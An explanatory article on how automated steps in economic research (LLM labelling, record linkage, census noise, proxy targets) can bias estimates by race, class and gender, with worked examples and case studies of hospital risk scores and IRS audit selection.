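# Algorithmic bias in economic analysis: how automated pipelines can skew results by class, race and gender

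## What does it mean for an economic estimate to be biased against a group?

Algorithmic bias in economic analysis is systematic error that software introduces into economic estimates, distorting them more for some groups, such as women, Black households or people on low incomes, than for others. Most of the literature on algorithmic bias deals with decisions about individuals, such as who gets a loan or bail. Economic research produces estimates, such as a pay gap, a poverty rate or the effect of a training course on earnings. A wrong estimate in a working paper doesn't harm anyone immediately. But governments use such estimates to set budgets and other economists build on them, so an error about a group can spread into policy and further research before anyone feels its effects.

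### From raw data to a published number

Suppose an economist studies whether a small-business loan programme serves women as well as men. She first collects the programme's loan records and the text of the applicants' websites, then links each application to a tax record by name and address. In the measurement step, she infers each owner's sex from their first name, because the records don't give it, and uses the website text to sort firms into industries. She then estimates the gap in approval rates with a regression, a method that relates an outcome to several variables at once, so that she can compare women and men with firms of similar size in the same industry. Finally, she reports the result in a table and in the abstract, and it may also become a headline.

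The *estimand* is the quantity the researcher wants to measure, here the gap in approval between comparable women and men. Each step of the analysis can move the estimate away from the estimand, and can do so unevenly across groups. For example, a woman who changed her name when she married may drop out when records are linked, and a firm with no website has no text to sort. An *automated pipeline* is a chain of such steps that software runs in sequence, with little human review between them.

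Economists have run regressions on computers for decades. After 2022, they began handing much of the work around the regression to large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on large amounts of text that can read, label and write text and code. *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), a survey of 1,260 researchers by the AI company Anthropic, found that 39% of the economists surveyed in February and March 2026 used coding agents, which write and run analysis code on their own, more than once a week. The figure is probably too high for the profession, because Anthropic recruited respondents by offering access to its own product.

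Counts of disclosed AI use probably understate actual use, because they depend on authors choosing to mention the tool. *AI and the research assistant* (Fourie, 2026) followed 24 series of economics working papers and found that disclosed use rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about one paper in five in July–October 2026. Where the disclosure gave enough detail, four in five covered coding, data preparation, search or analysis, and most of the rest covered only writing. *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?* (Wallsten, 2026) looked at 11,718 papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research, the best-known American series, and found a rise from none to about one in twenty. In that series' small methods section, 8 of 28 papers disclosed AI use in 2026. Among policy researchers more broadly, nearly two-thirds of the 322 who answered the *2026 AI Survey* (2026) by APPAM, the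 American association for policy analysis, said they used AI in their work at least weekly.

Claude, Anthropic's model, carried out Wallsten's study under his direction, from retrieving the papers to drafting the text. In *Agentic Workflows for Economic Research*, Dawid, Harting and colleagues (2026) built a system that covers seven stages: proposing a question, literature, modelling, data, code, estimation and the written report. An economist reviews each stage. Runs that chained the stages together finished in hours. Some agents now choose the analysis as well as run it.

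A pipeline can copy every figure correctly, cite only real papers and run the regression without error, while one of its variables is wrong more often for women than for men. Jason Furman, who was Barack Obama's chief White House economist, told Irwin (2026), in *AI economic research is getting really good*, that AI output with proper fact-checking is more reliable than any human's. He may well be right, but that would not settle whether an estimate is biased against a group.

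### Three things called bias

In statistics the word has a dry meaning. An estimate is biased if its average over many repetitions of the study differs from the true value:

bias = average of the estimate − true value of the estimand

The bias in an estimated gap between two groups is the average error for one group minus the average error for the other. These averages are over repeated samples, so a chance error in one sample isn't bias, and it doesn't matter whether anyone intended the result. A method that overstates everyone's income by $1,000 still gets the income gap between men and women right, but one that overstates only men's income by $1,000 gets the gap wrong by $1,000.

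A biased estimate is different from an unfair decision about an individual. The standard example of the latter is COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending and that many American courts consult on bail and sentencing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the news site ProPublica reported in 2016 that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Yet Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. Both findings were true, and scholars still dispute which of them, if either, measures fairness. More data would not settle the dispute because it is about what people owe one another.

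An estimate's accuracy doesn't settle whether it is biased against a group. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, imagines a firm whose software predicts that one Black employee is likely to have children and another to look after elderly relatives, and passes both over for promotion. In this imagined case, an economist testifies that the system is not biased, since it maximises profit as intended. Kasy objects that people move from a statistical claim (the predictions are right on average) to a moral one (the inequality is justified) without noticing that the two are different.

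Bias can also take the form of prejudice in what a model writes or how it rates people. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 language models on pairs of short texts with the same content, one in Standard American English and the other in African American Vernacular English. All 19 models rated the tone of the African American Vernacular English texts as professional less often, by an average of 77 percentage points.

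General definitions of bias group together prejudicial, unjust and inaccurate outcomes, as the encyclopedia entry *Algorithmic Bias* (Birhane, 2026) does. This is fine for many purposes, since the three often occur together. But it makes an economic estimate harder to interpret, because each kind of outcome has a different test and a different remedy.

Prejudice in a model can produce statistical bias in a study even when no one makes a decision about any worker. Suppose an economist wants to know how much of the pay gap between Black and white workers reflects the tone of their messages to customers, and has a language model score the messages. If the model marks down a dialect that Black workers use more often, scores will differ by race even among workers whose tone is the same. She then adds the score to her regression as a control. If tone affects pay, she will attribute too much of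 the racial pay gap to tone and underestimate the gap that remains.

A prejudiced model biases an estimate only if its errors correlate with the variables in the analysis. If the economist compares messages by the same workers before and after a pay rise, a constant markdown affects both sets of messages equally and cancels out.

### A true gap is not a biased estimate

The average Black American has less income and wealth than the average white American, so a study that finds this gap has measured a real difference. Kasy points out that even a classifier that never errs will give different rates for two groups whose true rates differ. The gap may be unjust, and a bank that acts on it may compound an old injustice, but forcing the estimate to show equality would hide the injustice from the people who want to end it.

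The size of a gap doesn't show whether the estimate is biased, because bias can only be judged once the estimand, the quantity being estimated, has been named. The raw pay gap between women and men is a different quantity from the gap between women and men in the same job. Estimates of both can be statistically unbiased, and the second is not a corrected version of the first.

Harder cases arise when economists use data that accurately measure one thing to estimate another. Arrest records may give an unbiased estimate of arrests, but they also depend on where the police patrol, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. A study that uses them to estimate crime will therefore produce a biased estimate, overstating crime among heavily policed groups.

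### Random and differential error

*Random error* in a measurement is unrelated to group membership or any other variable in the analysis, while the size or direction of *differential error* depends on at least one of them.

Random error has a reputation for being harmless, which it only partly deserves. In an outcome such as income it mostly cancels out and leaves a noisier estimate. In an explanatory variable it pulls the estimate towards zero. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) gives the standard formula, for a regression on a variable that a machine-learning model has predicted:

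estimated slope = true slope × V / (V + E)

Here V is the variance (the spread) of the true variable and E is the variance of the error. If a year of schooling raises pay by 10%, V is 4 and E is 1, the regression estimate is 8%. In a separate regression for a group whose members differ less in their schooling, so that V is 1 and E is still 1, the estimate is 5%. The study therefore finds that the second group gains less from schooling, even though schooling raises pay equally in both groups and the error is equally random in both.

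Differential error can do its damage without any such help. Suppose a classifier reads bank records and flags households in financial hardship. In each of two groups, 20% of households really are in hardship, and the classifier catches 90% of them. Among the others it wrongly flags 5% in group A and 15% in group B. Per 1,000 households:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly in hardship | 200 | 200 |
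| Of these, flagged | 180 | 180 |
| Not in hardship | 800 | 800 |
| Of these, wrongly flagged | 40 | 120 |
| Total flagged | 220 | 300 |
| Observed hardship rate | 22% | 30% |
| Households classified correctly | 94% | 86% |

The study reports a gap of 8 percentage points when there is no gap. If the groups are equal in size, the classifier is right 90% of the time, which most readers would find reassuring.

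A second classifier also catches 90% of true cases but wrongly flags 10% of the others in both groups. It puts hardship at 26% in each group, which overstates the level but correctly shows no gap between them. Both classifiers have an overall accuracy of 90%, so that figure can't be used to distinguish them.

The same errors can also hide a gap. If the true hardship rate were about 29.4% in group A and 20% in group B, the first classifier would report 30% for both, and the published table would show no gap instead of one of more than nine points.

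A larger sample makes the false gap look more certain without removing it. With 1,000 households per group, the 95% confidence interval around the gap runs from roughly 4 to 12 points. With 100,000 per group, it runs from 7.6 to 8.4. Checking some households in each group by a trusted method does help, because it reveals the two false-flag rates and lets the researcher correct the estimate.

The example follows an old rule, which Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan restate for language models in *Large Language Models* (2024). When a model's label is the outcome in a regression, the bias in each coefficient equals the coefficient from regressing the model's errors on the same variables. In the hardship example, the average error is +2 points in group A and +10 in group B, which produces the false gap of 8. They also prove that a limit on the size of the model's errors limits the bias but can't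 rule it out, because errors within that limit can still differ between groups.

Farahat (2026) shows how large the effect can be in real data. *Who Is the Regression About?* estimates how much more remote jobs pay, using 35,618 LinkedIn postings that a small language model had sorted into remote and on-site. The premium was 0.086 log points (about 9%) with the model's labels, and 0.14 (about 15%) after auditing a sample of postings and correcting the estimate.

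The usual quality check would have missed the problem because it measures how many of the postings flagged as remote really are, and nearly all of them were. But the model had missed 55% of the remote jobs, and those paid 8 log points more than comparable ones it caught. The model detected remote work when a short posting announced it at the top but missed it when a long posting mentioned it once, and long postings tend to advertise better-paid jobs. When Farahat kept the number of misses the same but picked them at random, about two-thirds of the bias disappeared, so most of it came from which jobs the model missed. The groups here were kinds of job and no prejudice was involved, but the arithmetic would be the same for groups of people.

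Bias can come from the model as well as from the labels. *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) examines models that predict how much a treatment or programme would help each person. The predictions showed no bias over the whole population, but they understated the benefit for the larger group and overstated it for the smaller one. Such models smooth their predictions to avoid fitting noise. When groups differ in size and make-up, the errors from smoothing may not cancel within each group, even if they cancel overall.

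In the hardship example, the error runs "against" group B in the statistical sense that group B's observed rate is too high, but whether this hurts group B depends on how the estimate is used. If the city distributes relief money in proportion to the observed rates, group B gets 58% of it instead of half. If the label were benefit fraud instead of hardship, with the same numbers, the error would subject group B to more investigation.

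### How errors grow along the chain

In a pipeline, each step's output becomes the next step's input. Dawid and colleagues describe how errors carry forward this way in agent systems: an invented citation can become a modelling assumption, and a misread data series can become an estimate. The resulting number then appears in the report with no sign that it is doubtful.

An error in one study can also cause a different error in the next. Suppose a second study measures the income of the flagged households in the table, and that in both groups households in hardship earn $20,000 on average and the others earn $40,000. In group A, 82% of flagged households are actually in hardship, so the average income of those flagged is about $23,600. In group B only 60% are, so the average is $28,000. The second study will report that struggling households in group B earn $4,400 more than those in group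 A. An official who read both studies would conclude that hardship is more common in group B but also milder. The two findings seem to complement each other, but both result from the same false flags.

Policy can feed the error back into the data. If a city enrols households according to the flags, its programme records will contain more of group B, and a later model trained on those records will learn the false gap as if it were real. Something similar happens with arrest data when police send patrols to wherever past arrests were highest.

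Decisions also determine what data can be collected later. A lender learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, which Kasy lists among the reasons prediction systems go wrong. If a lender rejects people because of a mistaken estimate, it never gets the repayment data that would have revealed the mistake. The strength of this feedback depends on how closely policy follows the estimate, and many working papers influence no policy at all.

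### The groups are measured too

So far we have assumed that we know whether each household belongs to group A or group B. In real studies, researchers have to determine group membership, often with software. Anthropic's survey reported that men had adopted coding agents at more than twice the rate of women, but "men" and "women" meant researchers with typically male and typically female first names.

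Mistakes in assigning people to groups blur the comparison between those groups. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) shows that when a regression uses race guessed from other information, each coefficient becomes a weighted mixture of the true effects for several groups, so the coefficient reported for Black people partly reflects effects for people who are not Black.

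Even a perfectly recorded category may be too coarse for the question. Törnberg concedes that labels such as "Asian", "Hispanic" and "Arab" each cover a wide variety of people. If half of a category earns $40,000 and the other half $80,000, its average is the same as that of a group in which everyone earns $60,000, so a table of group averages will show no difference. Similarly, a researcher checking the software can find an acceptable error rate for "Asian" respondents and never learn that nearly all the errors fall on one community within the category.

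## Who is missing from the data before the analysis starts?

A household that a classifier mislabels is at least in the data, where a later check might catch the mistake. Other households never reach the data at all, and nothing in the file shows who they are. The error this causes depends on how many people are missing and on how much they differ from those who remain. For any average,

error = share missing × (average among people in the data − average among people missing)

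Suppose a survey asks tenants and homeowners whether they are behind on their housing payments. In both groups, 10% of those who answer are behind, as are 20% of those who don't answer. If 40% of tenants and 10% of homeowners don't answer, the true rates are 14% and 11%, but the measured rate is 10% for both, which hides the three-point gap. A low response rate alone would not bias these figures if the people who didn't answer were behind at the same rate as those who did.

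Surveys tend to miss people who move often, work nights, distrust officials or don't speak the interviewer's language. Many economists have turned to administrative data, the records that governments and firms keep for their own purposes, partly because these don't depend on people agreeing to answer. But a payroll file omits a cleaner who works for cash, and a file of bank transactions omits a family without an account. Data from phones and apps leave out people without them, a problem when researchers map poverty from phone records. The same family may be missing from all of these sources, so adding a second one can recover fewer people than researchers hope.

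### Gaps in the official count

Analysts usually find out who is missing from a dataset by comparing it with the census, but the census misses people too. In *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion*, Tucker (2025) cites estimates that the 2020 American census undercounted renters by 1.5%, Black Americans by 3.3% and Hispanic Americans by more than 4%. She also describes Tiberius, the system the American government used to allocate scarce Covid-19 vaccines. It took its population figures from a 2018 Census Bureau survey that, she argues, undercounts some of the groups the pandemic hit hardest.

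The Census Bureau also adds errors to its published data on purpose, because someone with enough computing power could combine many published tables and work out individual people's answers. For the 2020 census, it added random noise to most population counts, though not to the states' total populations. The noise matters mainly for small groups and small places, because an error of 5 is 12.5% of a count of 40 but only about 0.1% of a count of 4,000.

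The noise can also push small counts upward. In a simplified case, a village has two Native American residents and the noise is −5, 0 or +5 with equal probability. The Bureau doesn't publish negative counts, so the published figure is 0, 2 or 7, which averages 3. For a group of 200, the published figure would average 200. Because the parts have to add up to the total, the surplus in the small counts is taken from the large ones. Economists can remove much of the noise by adding neighbouring areas together, but they lose local detail they may have wanted.

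A group can also be missing from the statistics because forms have no category for it. American forms long counted people of Middle Eastern or North African origin as white. In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to add a separate category for them by 2029. By contrast, an executive order of January 2025 required agencies to stop asking about gender identity on their forms. Analysts using a survey that follows the order can still compare women with men, but they can't compare transgender people's incomes with anyone else's.

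### When a system returns nothing

Tucker, an economist at MIT, focuses mainly on systems that make predictions about a person on the spot, such as credit scoring models and résumé filters. These systems need data on many people to train the model, and then data on the person they are assessing. Most research on bias deals with training. Tucker uses *algorithmic exclusion* to mean failure or harm that occurs because the system has too little data on the individual. She compares it to satellite navigation in a tunnel, where the map may be perfect but the system can't tell the driver how far away the exit is. Likewise, a credit model that requires five years of formal income history will return no score for someone who has lived on informal or gig work.

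Audits of a system's predictions overlook people the system never scored. For example, a lender's model might produce scores for 95% of white applicants but only 70% of Black applicants, and approve the same share of each group's scored applicants. An economist who studied only the scored applications would find equal treatment.

Rent is Tucker's main example of a missing input. American credit files normally record mortgage payments but not rent, so a tenant can pay on time for twenty years without building a credit record. In 2023 Black households lived in 8% of owner-occupied homes and 19% of rented ones, so the omission affects them disproportionately. Some landlords report rent, but one reporting service charges tenants $5 a month, and lenders can ignore the data. Tucker concedes that compulsory reporting might raise rents, and that nobody knows how much it would improve credit scores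 or whether it would narrow racial gaps.

Her modest regulatory proposal would add exclusion to the harms that agencies should look for under American bills on algorithmic bias. Audits would have to identify people who lack the data a system requires, and credit agencies would have to tell applicants which missing information might have changed the decision. She does not recommend what a firm should do once it finds that it is excluding people, which makes the proposal easier to carry out but limits what it could achieve.

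Firms can impute missing values by filling them in from similar people, but Tucker argues that imputation needs some data to work from and that many systems in practice return no prediction. She accepts the objection that some people are better off unseen in the case of systems built to find undocumented immigrants, and she would exempt people who deliberately avoid leaving a digital trail. Firms might respond by issuing poor predictions instead of none, though she thinks a poor prediction at least gives an auditor something to examine.

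She is less convincing when she argues that exclusion is easy to audit because missing data are observable. This is true of blank fields, but she also says that the dataset often has no row for the person. An auditor can discover that only by comparing the dataset with an outside count of who should be in it.

### Thin credit files

Some people have only a thin credit file, which covers few loans or few years. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) measured how such files affect the accuracy of credit scores. They linked the credit reports of 50 million anonymised Americans to property deeds, marketing data and information on lenders, and studied people who had applied for mortgages.

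Since lenders have no repayment data on the applicants they reject, Blattner and Nelson checked whether each applicant, accepted or not, fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan in the two years after applying. They then measured how well credit scores at the time of application predicted these defaults. Their main measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen person who defaults had a worse score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. It ranges from 0.5 for random guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking. The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for everyone else.

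Blattner and Nelson built their own credit scoring model, using up to 219 variables from the credit reports of about 365,000 applicants, but the gap in accuracy between groups hardly changed. Training a separate model for each group or giving the groups equal weight in training made little difference, because the problem lay in the credit files. Scores had an AUC of 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with ten to fourteen, and minority consumers were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Thin files, past defaults and a narrow mix of loans together accounted for roughly half of the gap. The cause of the rest is less clear. Adding records of payday loans didn't reduce it, and incomes that vary more from year to year may make default harder to predict.

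Blattner and Nelson estimated a model of mortgage lending to measure how the noise affects approvals. Lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and more than 50% of others. When they gave minority applicants scores as precise as everyone else's in the model, without changing their actual risk of default, the approval rate for minority applicants rose by 8 percentage points, about half the gap. The gain for low-income applicants was smaller. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including perfect competition among lenders, so they are less certain than the measured differences in accuracy.

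The finding matters for research as well as lending, because economists often control for the credit score to compare equally risky borrowers. When the score is noisy, the best guess of a person's true risk lies closer to their group's average. Two groups with different average risks will therefore default at different rates even at the same score. Blattner and Nelson's simulations reproduce this pattern with noise alone, though researchers have often read it as a sign that the score is biased against one of the groups.

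### Matching records across sources

The credit bureau in that study could match people by Social Security number. Economists who work with old or public records usually have little more than a name, an age and a birthplace. To follow people from one source to another they use automated record linkage, in which software decides whether two records describe the same person. It usually has four steps:

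1. Clean the names. The software standardises spelling, often by turning names into codes for their sound, so that Smith and Smyth become the same.
2. Block. To save computing time, it compares records only within a block, for instance men born in Kentucky.
3. Score. It rates each possible pair by how similar the names are and how close the ages.
4. Accept. It keeps a pair that scores high enough and clearly beats the next-best candidate. Where several candidates tie, most methods drop the person.

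Each step in matching records can lose someone or link them to a stranger's record. One widely used code for grouping names by sound treats Meyer and Moore as the same name. The records are also poor. Two separate transcriptions of the 1940 American census disagree about the surname in a quarter of cases.

Bailey, Cole and colleagues (2020), in *How Well Do Automated Linking Methods Perform?*, tested four prominent automated methods for linking records, two of them in two versions each. They searched the 1940 census for 42,869 boys with birth certificates from Ohio and North Carolina. Trained reviewers, at least two for each boy, found 45% of them by hand. The automated methods linked between 28% and 52%. Where software and reviewers disagreed, new reviewers compared the candidates without knowing how each had been chosen. They rejected 15% to 37% of the automated links, against about 4%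 of those made by hand.

Human reviewers make mistakes, so Bailey and colleagues also built an artificial dataset in which they knew every true link. In this dataset, between 11% and 33% of the automated links were wrong. Every method also produced an imbalance in who got linked, which had to come from the method itself because the researchers had removed people from the dataset at random.

In the real data, false links were more common for boys whose parents had short names, which in that period went with less schooling and lower pay. This is differential error, and it affects one of the best-known statistics in the field, the elasticity of a son's income with respect to his father's. Links made by hand gave an elasticity of 0.24, meaning that when a father's income was 10% higher, his son's was about 2.4% higher. A false link pairs a father with somebody else's son, whose income has little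 to do with his, so false links pull the elasticity towards zero and make the country look more mobile than it was. Linking problems weakened the estimate by up to 29% according to the journal's abstract, but the manuscript gives 20%. With the false links removed, every method gave about 0.23.

Abramitzky, Boustan and colleagues (2021) are more optimistic. In *Automated Linking of Historical Data*, they conclude that automated methods perform well and that several produce fewer than 5% false links. The two teams disagree about the level of error, but both describe a trade-off in which stricter rules produce fewer false links and also fewer true ones. A researcher who follows the advice to be strict will have more accurate links for a smaller and possibly less representative group of people.

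### Who gets linked

Missing links can distort a result even if every accepted link is correct. Suppose 300 people in a group of 1,000 moved up in income between two censuses. They may be easier to link than the others, perhaps because they can read and spell their names consistently. If the software links 40% of them and 20% of the others, the linked sample contains 120 people who moved up and 140 who didn't, so the measured rate is 46% instead of the true 30%. In a second group with the same true rate, but whose members were all equally likely to be linked, the measured rate would be 30%. The study would then report a 16-point difference in opportunity between the groups, although their true rates were equal.

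Women who changed their surname at marriage are the largest group lost in record linkage. Bailey and colleagues left girls out of their test for this reason. Several well-known linked datasets contain no women, so much of what economists know about mobility in American history is about fathers and sons.

The losses by race and origin are less obvious. *Advancing the Frontier for Linking Subgroups in U.S. Census Records* (Haws, Buckles and Price, 2025) compares three widely used sets of links between the 1910 and 1920 censuses, for men only. In all three, several groups had less than half the match rate of US-born white men. East Asian immigrants had 9% of that rate in one dataset, and US-born Black men had just under half of it in the strictest dataset.

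To find out why, Haws and colleagues took links that family historians had made by hand and checked how many would meet the software's rules. All three methods reject a pair if the birth years differ by more than three years. About 90% of white Americans' links pass this test, but at some ages only 60% of Black Americans' links do, because people who had never been taught to read were less likely to report a consistent age. The methods also require the same country of birth, and many immigrants born in Austria-Hungary gave a different country in 1920, after the empire had broken up. The training data add to the problem, since one of the machine-learning methods learned from fewer than 1,500 examples, including 88 Black men and 119 immigrants.

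The Census Tree project has recovered many of these people with the help of amateur genealogists. On FamilySearch, a free website, users attach old records to their ancestors' profiles, and two census records attached to the same profile make a link. A descendant may know that the child Mary Gaddie became Mary Caswell, which no algorithm could infer from the census. In *Breakthroughs in Historical Record Linking Using Genealogy Data*, Buckles, Haws and colleagues (2023) started with 317 million such links, trained a machine-learning model on them and added links from other projects. The resulting dataset has more than 700 million links, including 314 million for women and 41.5 million for Black Americans. Between neighbouring censuses, it covers 58% to 79% of the women who could be linked and 69% to 86% of the men. Reviewers judged about nine in ten of a random sample of links to be correct.

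Earlier work had shown that immigrants' children rose faster on average than the children of US-born parents. With the larger dataset, Buckles and colleagues confirmed this in a 2024 revision and added daughters and ten more countries of origin. One of those countries was Mexico, and the sons of poor Mexican immigrants did markedly worse than the sons of other immigrants or of white Americans.

Black Americans are still under-represented in the data, and the people included are slightly more literate than the population. People also tend to research their own ancestors, so women without children are more likely to be missing. In a sample of women aged 35 in 1910, the Census Tree team found that 46% of those with children had a FamilySearch profile, compared with 18% of those without. The machine-learning model couldn't learn to match women across a change of surname, so those links depend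 heavily on what families know. A study of women's careers that relied on them would probably over-represent mothers.

Other records can nearly close the gap in linkage rates between men and women. In the online appendix to *Black Economic Progress in the Jim Crow South*, Mohammed and Mohnen started from applications for Social Security numbers, which ask for the parents' names. They linked 22.8% of Southern-born Black men and 22.3% of women in the same group to the 1940 census. More than three-quarters of both men and women were still missing.

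### What reweighting can repair

The standard remedy is to reweight the sample. The researcher estimates each person's chance of being included from characteristics such as age, place or literacy, and gives more weight to people whose chance was low. If the software links one in five members of a group, each linked member counts for five. This works when the missing people are similar to the people in the sample who share their recorded characteristics.

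The group of 1,000 shows what happens when they aren't. Let 400 of its members be literate, and let the software again link 40% of those who moved up and 20% of the rest, whether or not they can read. The researcher knows everyone's literacy from the first census and weights by it:

| | Literate | Not literate | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Truly moved up | 240 | 60 | 300 |
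| Linked | 128 | 132 | 260 |
| Linked and moved up | 96 | 24 | 120 |
| Weight per linked person | 3.13 | 4.55 | |
| Moved up, after weighting | 300 | 109 | 409 |

The weighted sample has the right share of literate people, but 41% of its members moved up, when the true figure is 30%. Weighting has removed the error from literacy. The remaining error comes from a difference in income growth among people with the same literacy, and the researcher can't weight by income growth because she doesn't observe it for anyone she failed to link. If the chance of a link had depended only on literacy, the weighted figure would have been 30%.

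It is hard to say how much this matters in practice. In Bailey and colleagues' study, reweighting changed most estimates only slightly, and false links distorted the results more than missing people did. Buckles and colleagues report that, after weighting, the Census Tree and an older set of links give almost the same estimate of how status passes from parents to children. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because the Census Tree includes links from the older project and both sets may be missing the same people.

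Haws and colleagues doubt that weights can adequately correct for the groups with the lowest match rates. At a rate of 4%, the lowest they found, each linked man would have to represent 25 men. They would rather link more people. Using the genealogists' links, they mapped 1.9 million spellings of surnames to half a million standard ones, including 36 spellings of the Italian name Bevilacqua. They also allowed an immigrant's recorded country of birth to differ between records, as long as the countries were in the same region. Their preliminary results suggest that such changes could greatly raise match rates for the groups that existing methods mostly miss.

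## What goes wrong when a convenient outcome replaces the one that matters?

Economists often want to study something that nobody records directly, such as how ill people are or how much crime they commit, so they use a *proxy*, a variable that is easier to obtain. Proxy bias arises when the relationship between the proxy and the quantity of interest differs between groups. Researchers can then be misled about one group even if the dataset includes everyone and the model predicts the proxy well for all of them.

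Suppose two patients are equally ill and each need care worth 10. The first gets all of it, but the second gets only 70%, perhaps because she can't take time off work to see a doctor. Their recorded spending is 10 and 7. If a hospital offers extra help to patients whose predicted spending is above 8, only the first qualifies. A more accurate model would not help, because perfect predictions of spending would still be 10 and 7.

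### Health spending and health need

In the best-known case, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to pick patients for programmes offering extra nursing attention and appointments. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers applied tools of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year. The algorithm used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs in the next year.

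Outsiders can rarely examine commercial algorithms, but here the researchers had the inputs, the predictions and the patients' later health. Their data covered insured patients, 6,079 Black and 43,539 white, at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

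Yet the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The gap in illness arose because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Black patients had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, inflexible jobs, distrust of doctors and the way doctors treat Black patients, but their data can't separate these causes.

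The study gives two estimates of how much the proxy mattered. One is a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients near the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The abstract reports this increase, but the simulation used illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no hospital could have known in advance.

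The second estimate is more useful to anyone building a model. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same patients, changing only the target, meaning the outcome each model learned to predict. For each model they then looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores:

| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% |
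|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the Black share. All three models did reasonably well at finding both expensive patients and sick ones, so a researcher comparing their accuracy would have had little reason to worry about the choice of target.

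Doctors made the final decisions but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have made that share 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. The published results therefore describe the algorithm as it was in the mid-2010s.

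### Who gets audited

In the hospital, the proxy stood in for something hard to measure. Tax audits raise a different problem, because choosing the target is partly a policy decision. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied 148 million American tax returns for 2014. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't record race, so they inferred it from names and addresses. They estimate that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Because audits are rare, the gap is about one percentage point.

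Much of the gap in audit rates between Black taxpayers and others came from people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which tops up the earnings of low-paid workers. The IRS audits these claimants more than most taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit. But that explains only part of the gap, because even among claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers 2.9 to 4.4 times as often as others.

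Software selected most of these audits without using race. According to public documents, its main programme looked for people who had overclaimed refundable credits, which the government pays even to people who owe no tax. Such a search gives less weight to underpayment through hidden income.

To find out what a different target would do, the researchers needed to know about errors on returns that the IRS had not chosen to audit. They used about 72,000 audits from 2010 to 2014 that the IRS had carried out on randomly selected taxpayers for research. With these, they simulated four ways of choosing the same number of EITC claimants:

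| How the IRS selects claimants | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual practice in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest true credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest true total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the target reverses the gap. The IRS keeps its selection rules confidential, but the simulated model that predicts credit overclaims closely matches actual practice, which suggests that the target is an important cause of the gap.

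The two targets lead auditors to different mistakes. About 27% of Black claimants had wrongly claimed a child or other dependent, compared with 16% of other claimants. One likely reason is that Black Americans are less likely to be married, and an adult generally can't claim an unmarried partner's child, even one they help support. The largest underpayments came mainly from people who hid so much business income that they appeared to qualify for the credit, and these people were disproportionately not Black.

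Choosing returns by predicted total underpayment would also find more money, an average of $10,164 per audit instead of $5,952. But auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. Elzayn and colleagues calculate that the extra money would far exceed the extra cost, though the IRS would probably have to do fewer audits in the short run.

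Whether this counts as proxy bias depends on the purpose of the audits. If the IRS wants to find unpaid tax, credit overclaims are a poor proxy, and Black claimants are audited more often as a result. If it wants to stop overpaid credits, it has the right target, and would still audit Black claimants more often even if it detected overclaims perfectly. But the actual gap in audit rates is larger than it would be if the IRS selected audits by true overclaims. Prediction errors may account for some of the difference, since birth records for Black taxpayers' children more often lack the father's identity.

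### What the IRS has changed

The IRS (2023) accepted the study's general findings in a letter to the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee. It promised far fewer postal audits of refundable credits and said it had changed how its risk scores used information about where children live.

*The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a later report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, confirms that EITC audits fell significantly and that a new scoring model largely replaced the old one in 2024. The IRS also planned two pilots. One, which began in August 2024, looks for false business expenses on returns that claim credits, following the Stanford-led study's argument about the choice of target. The other tests a machine-learning model against the existing rules. The agency had also filled in many missing parental Social Security numbers,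 but fathers' numbers were still often missing, especially for Black and Hispanic fathers.

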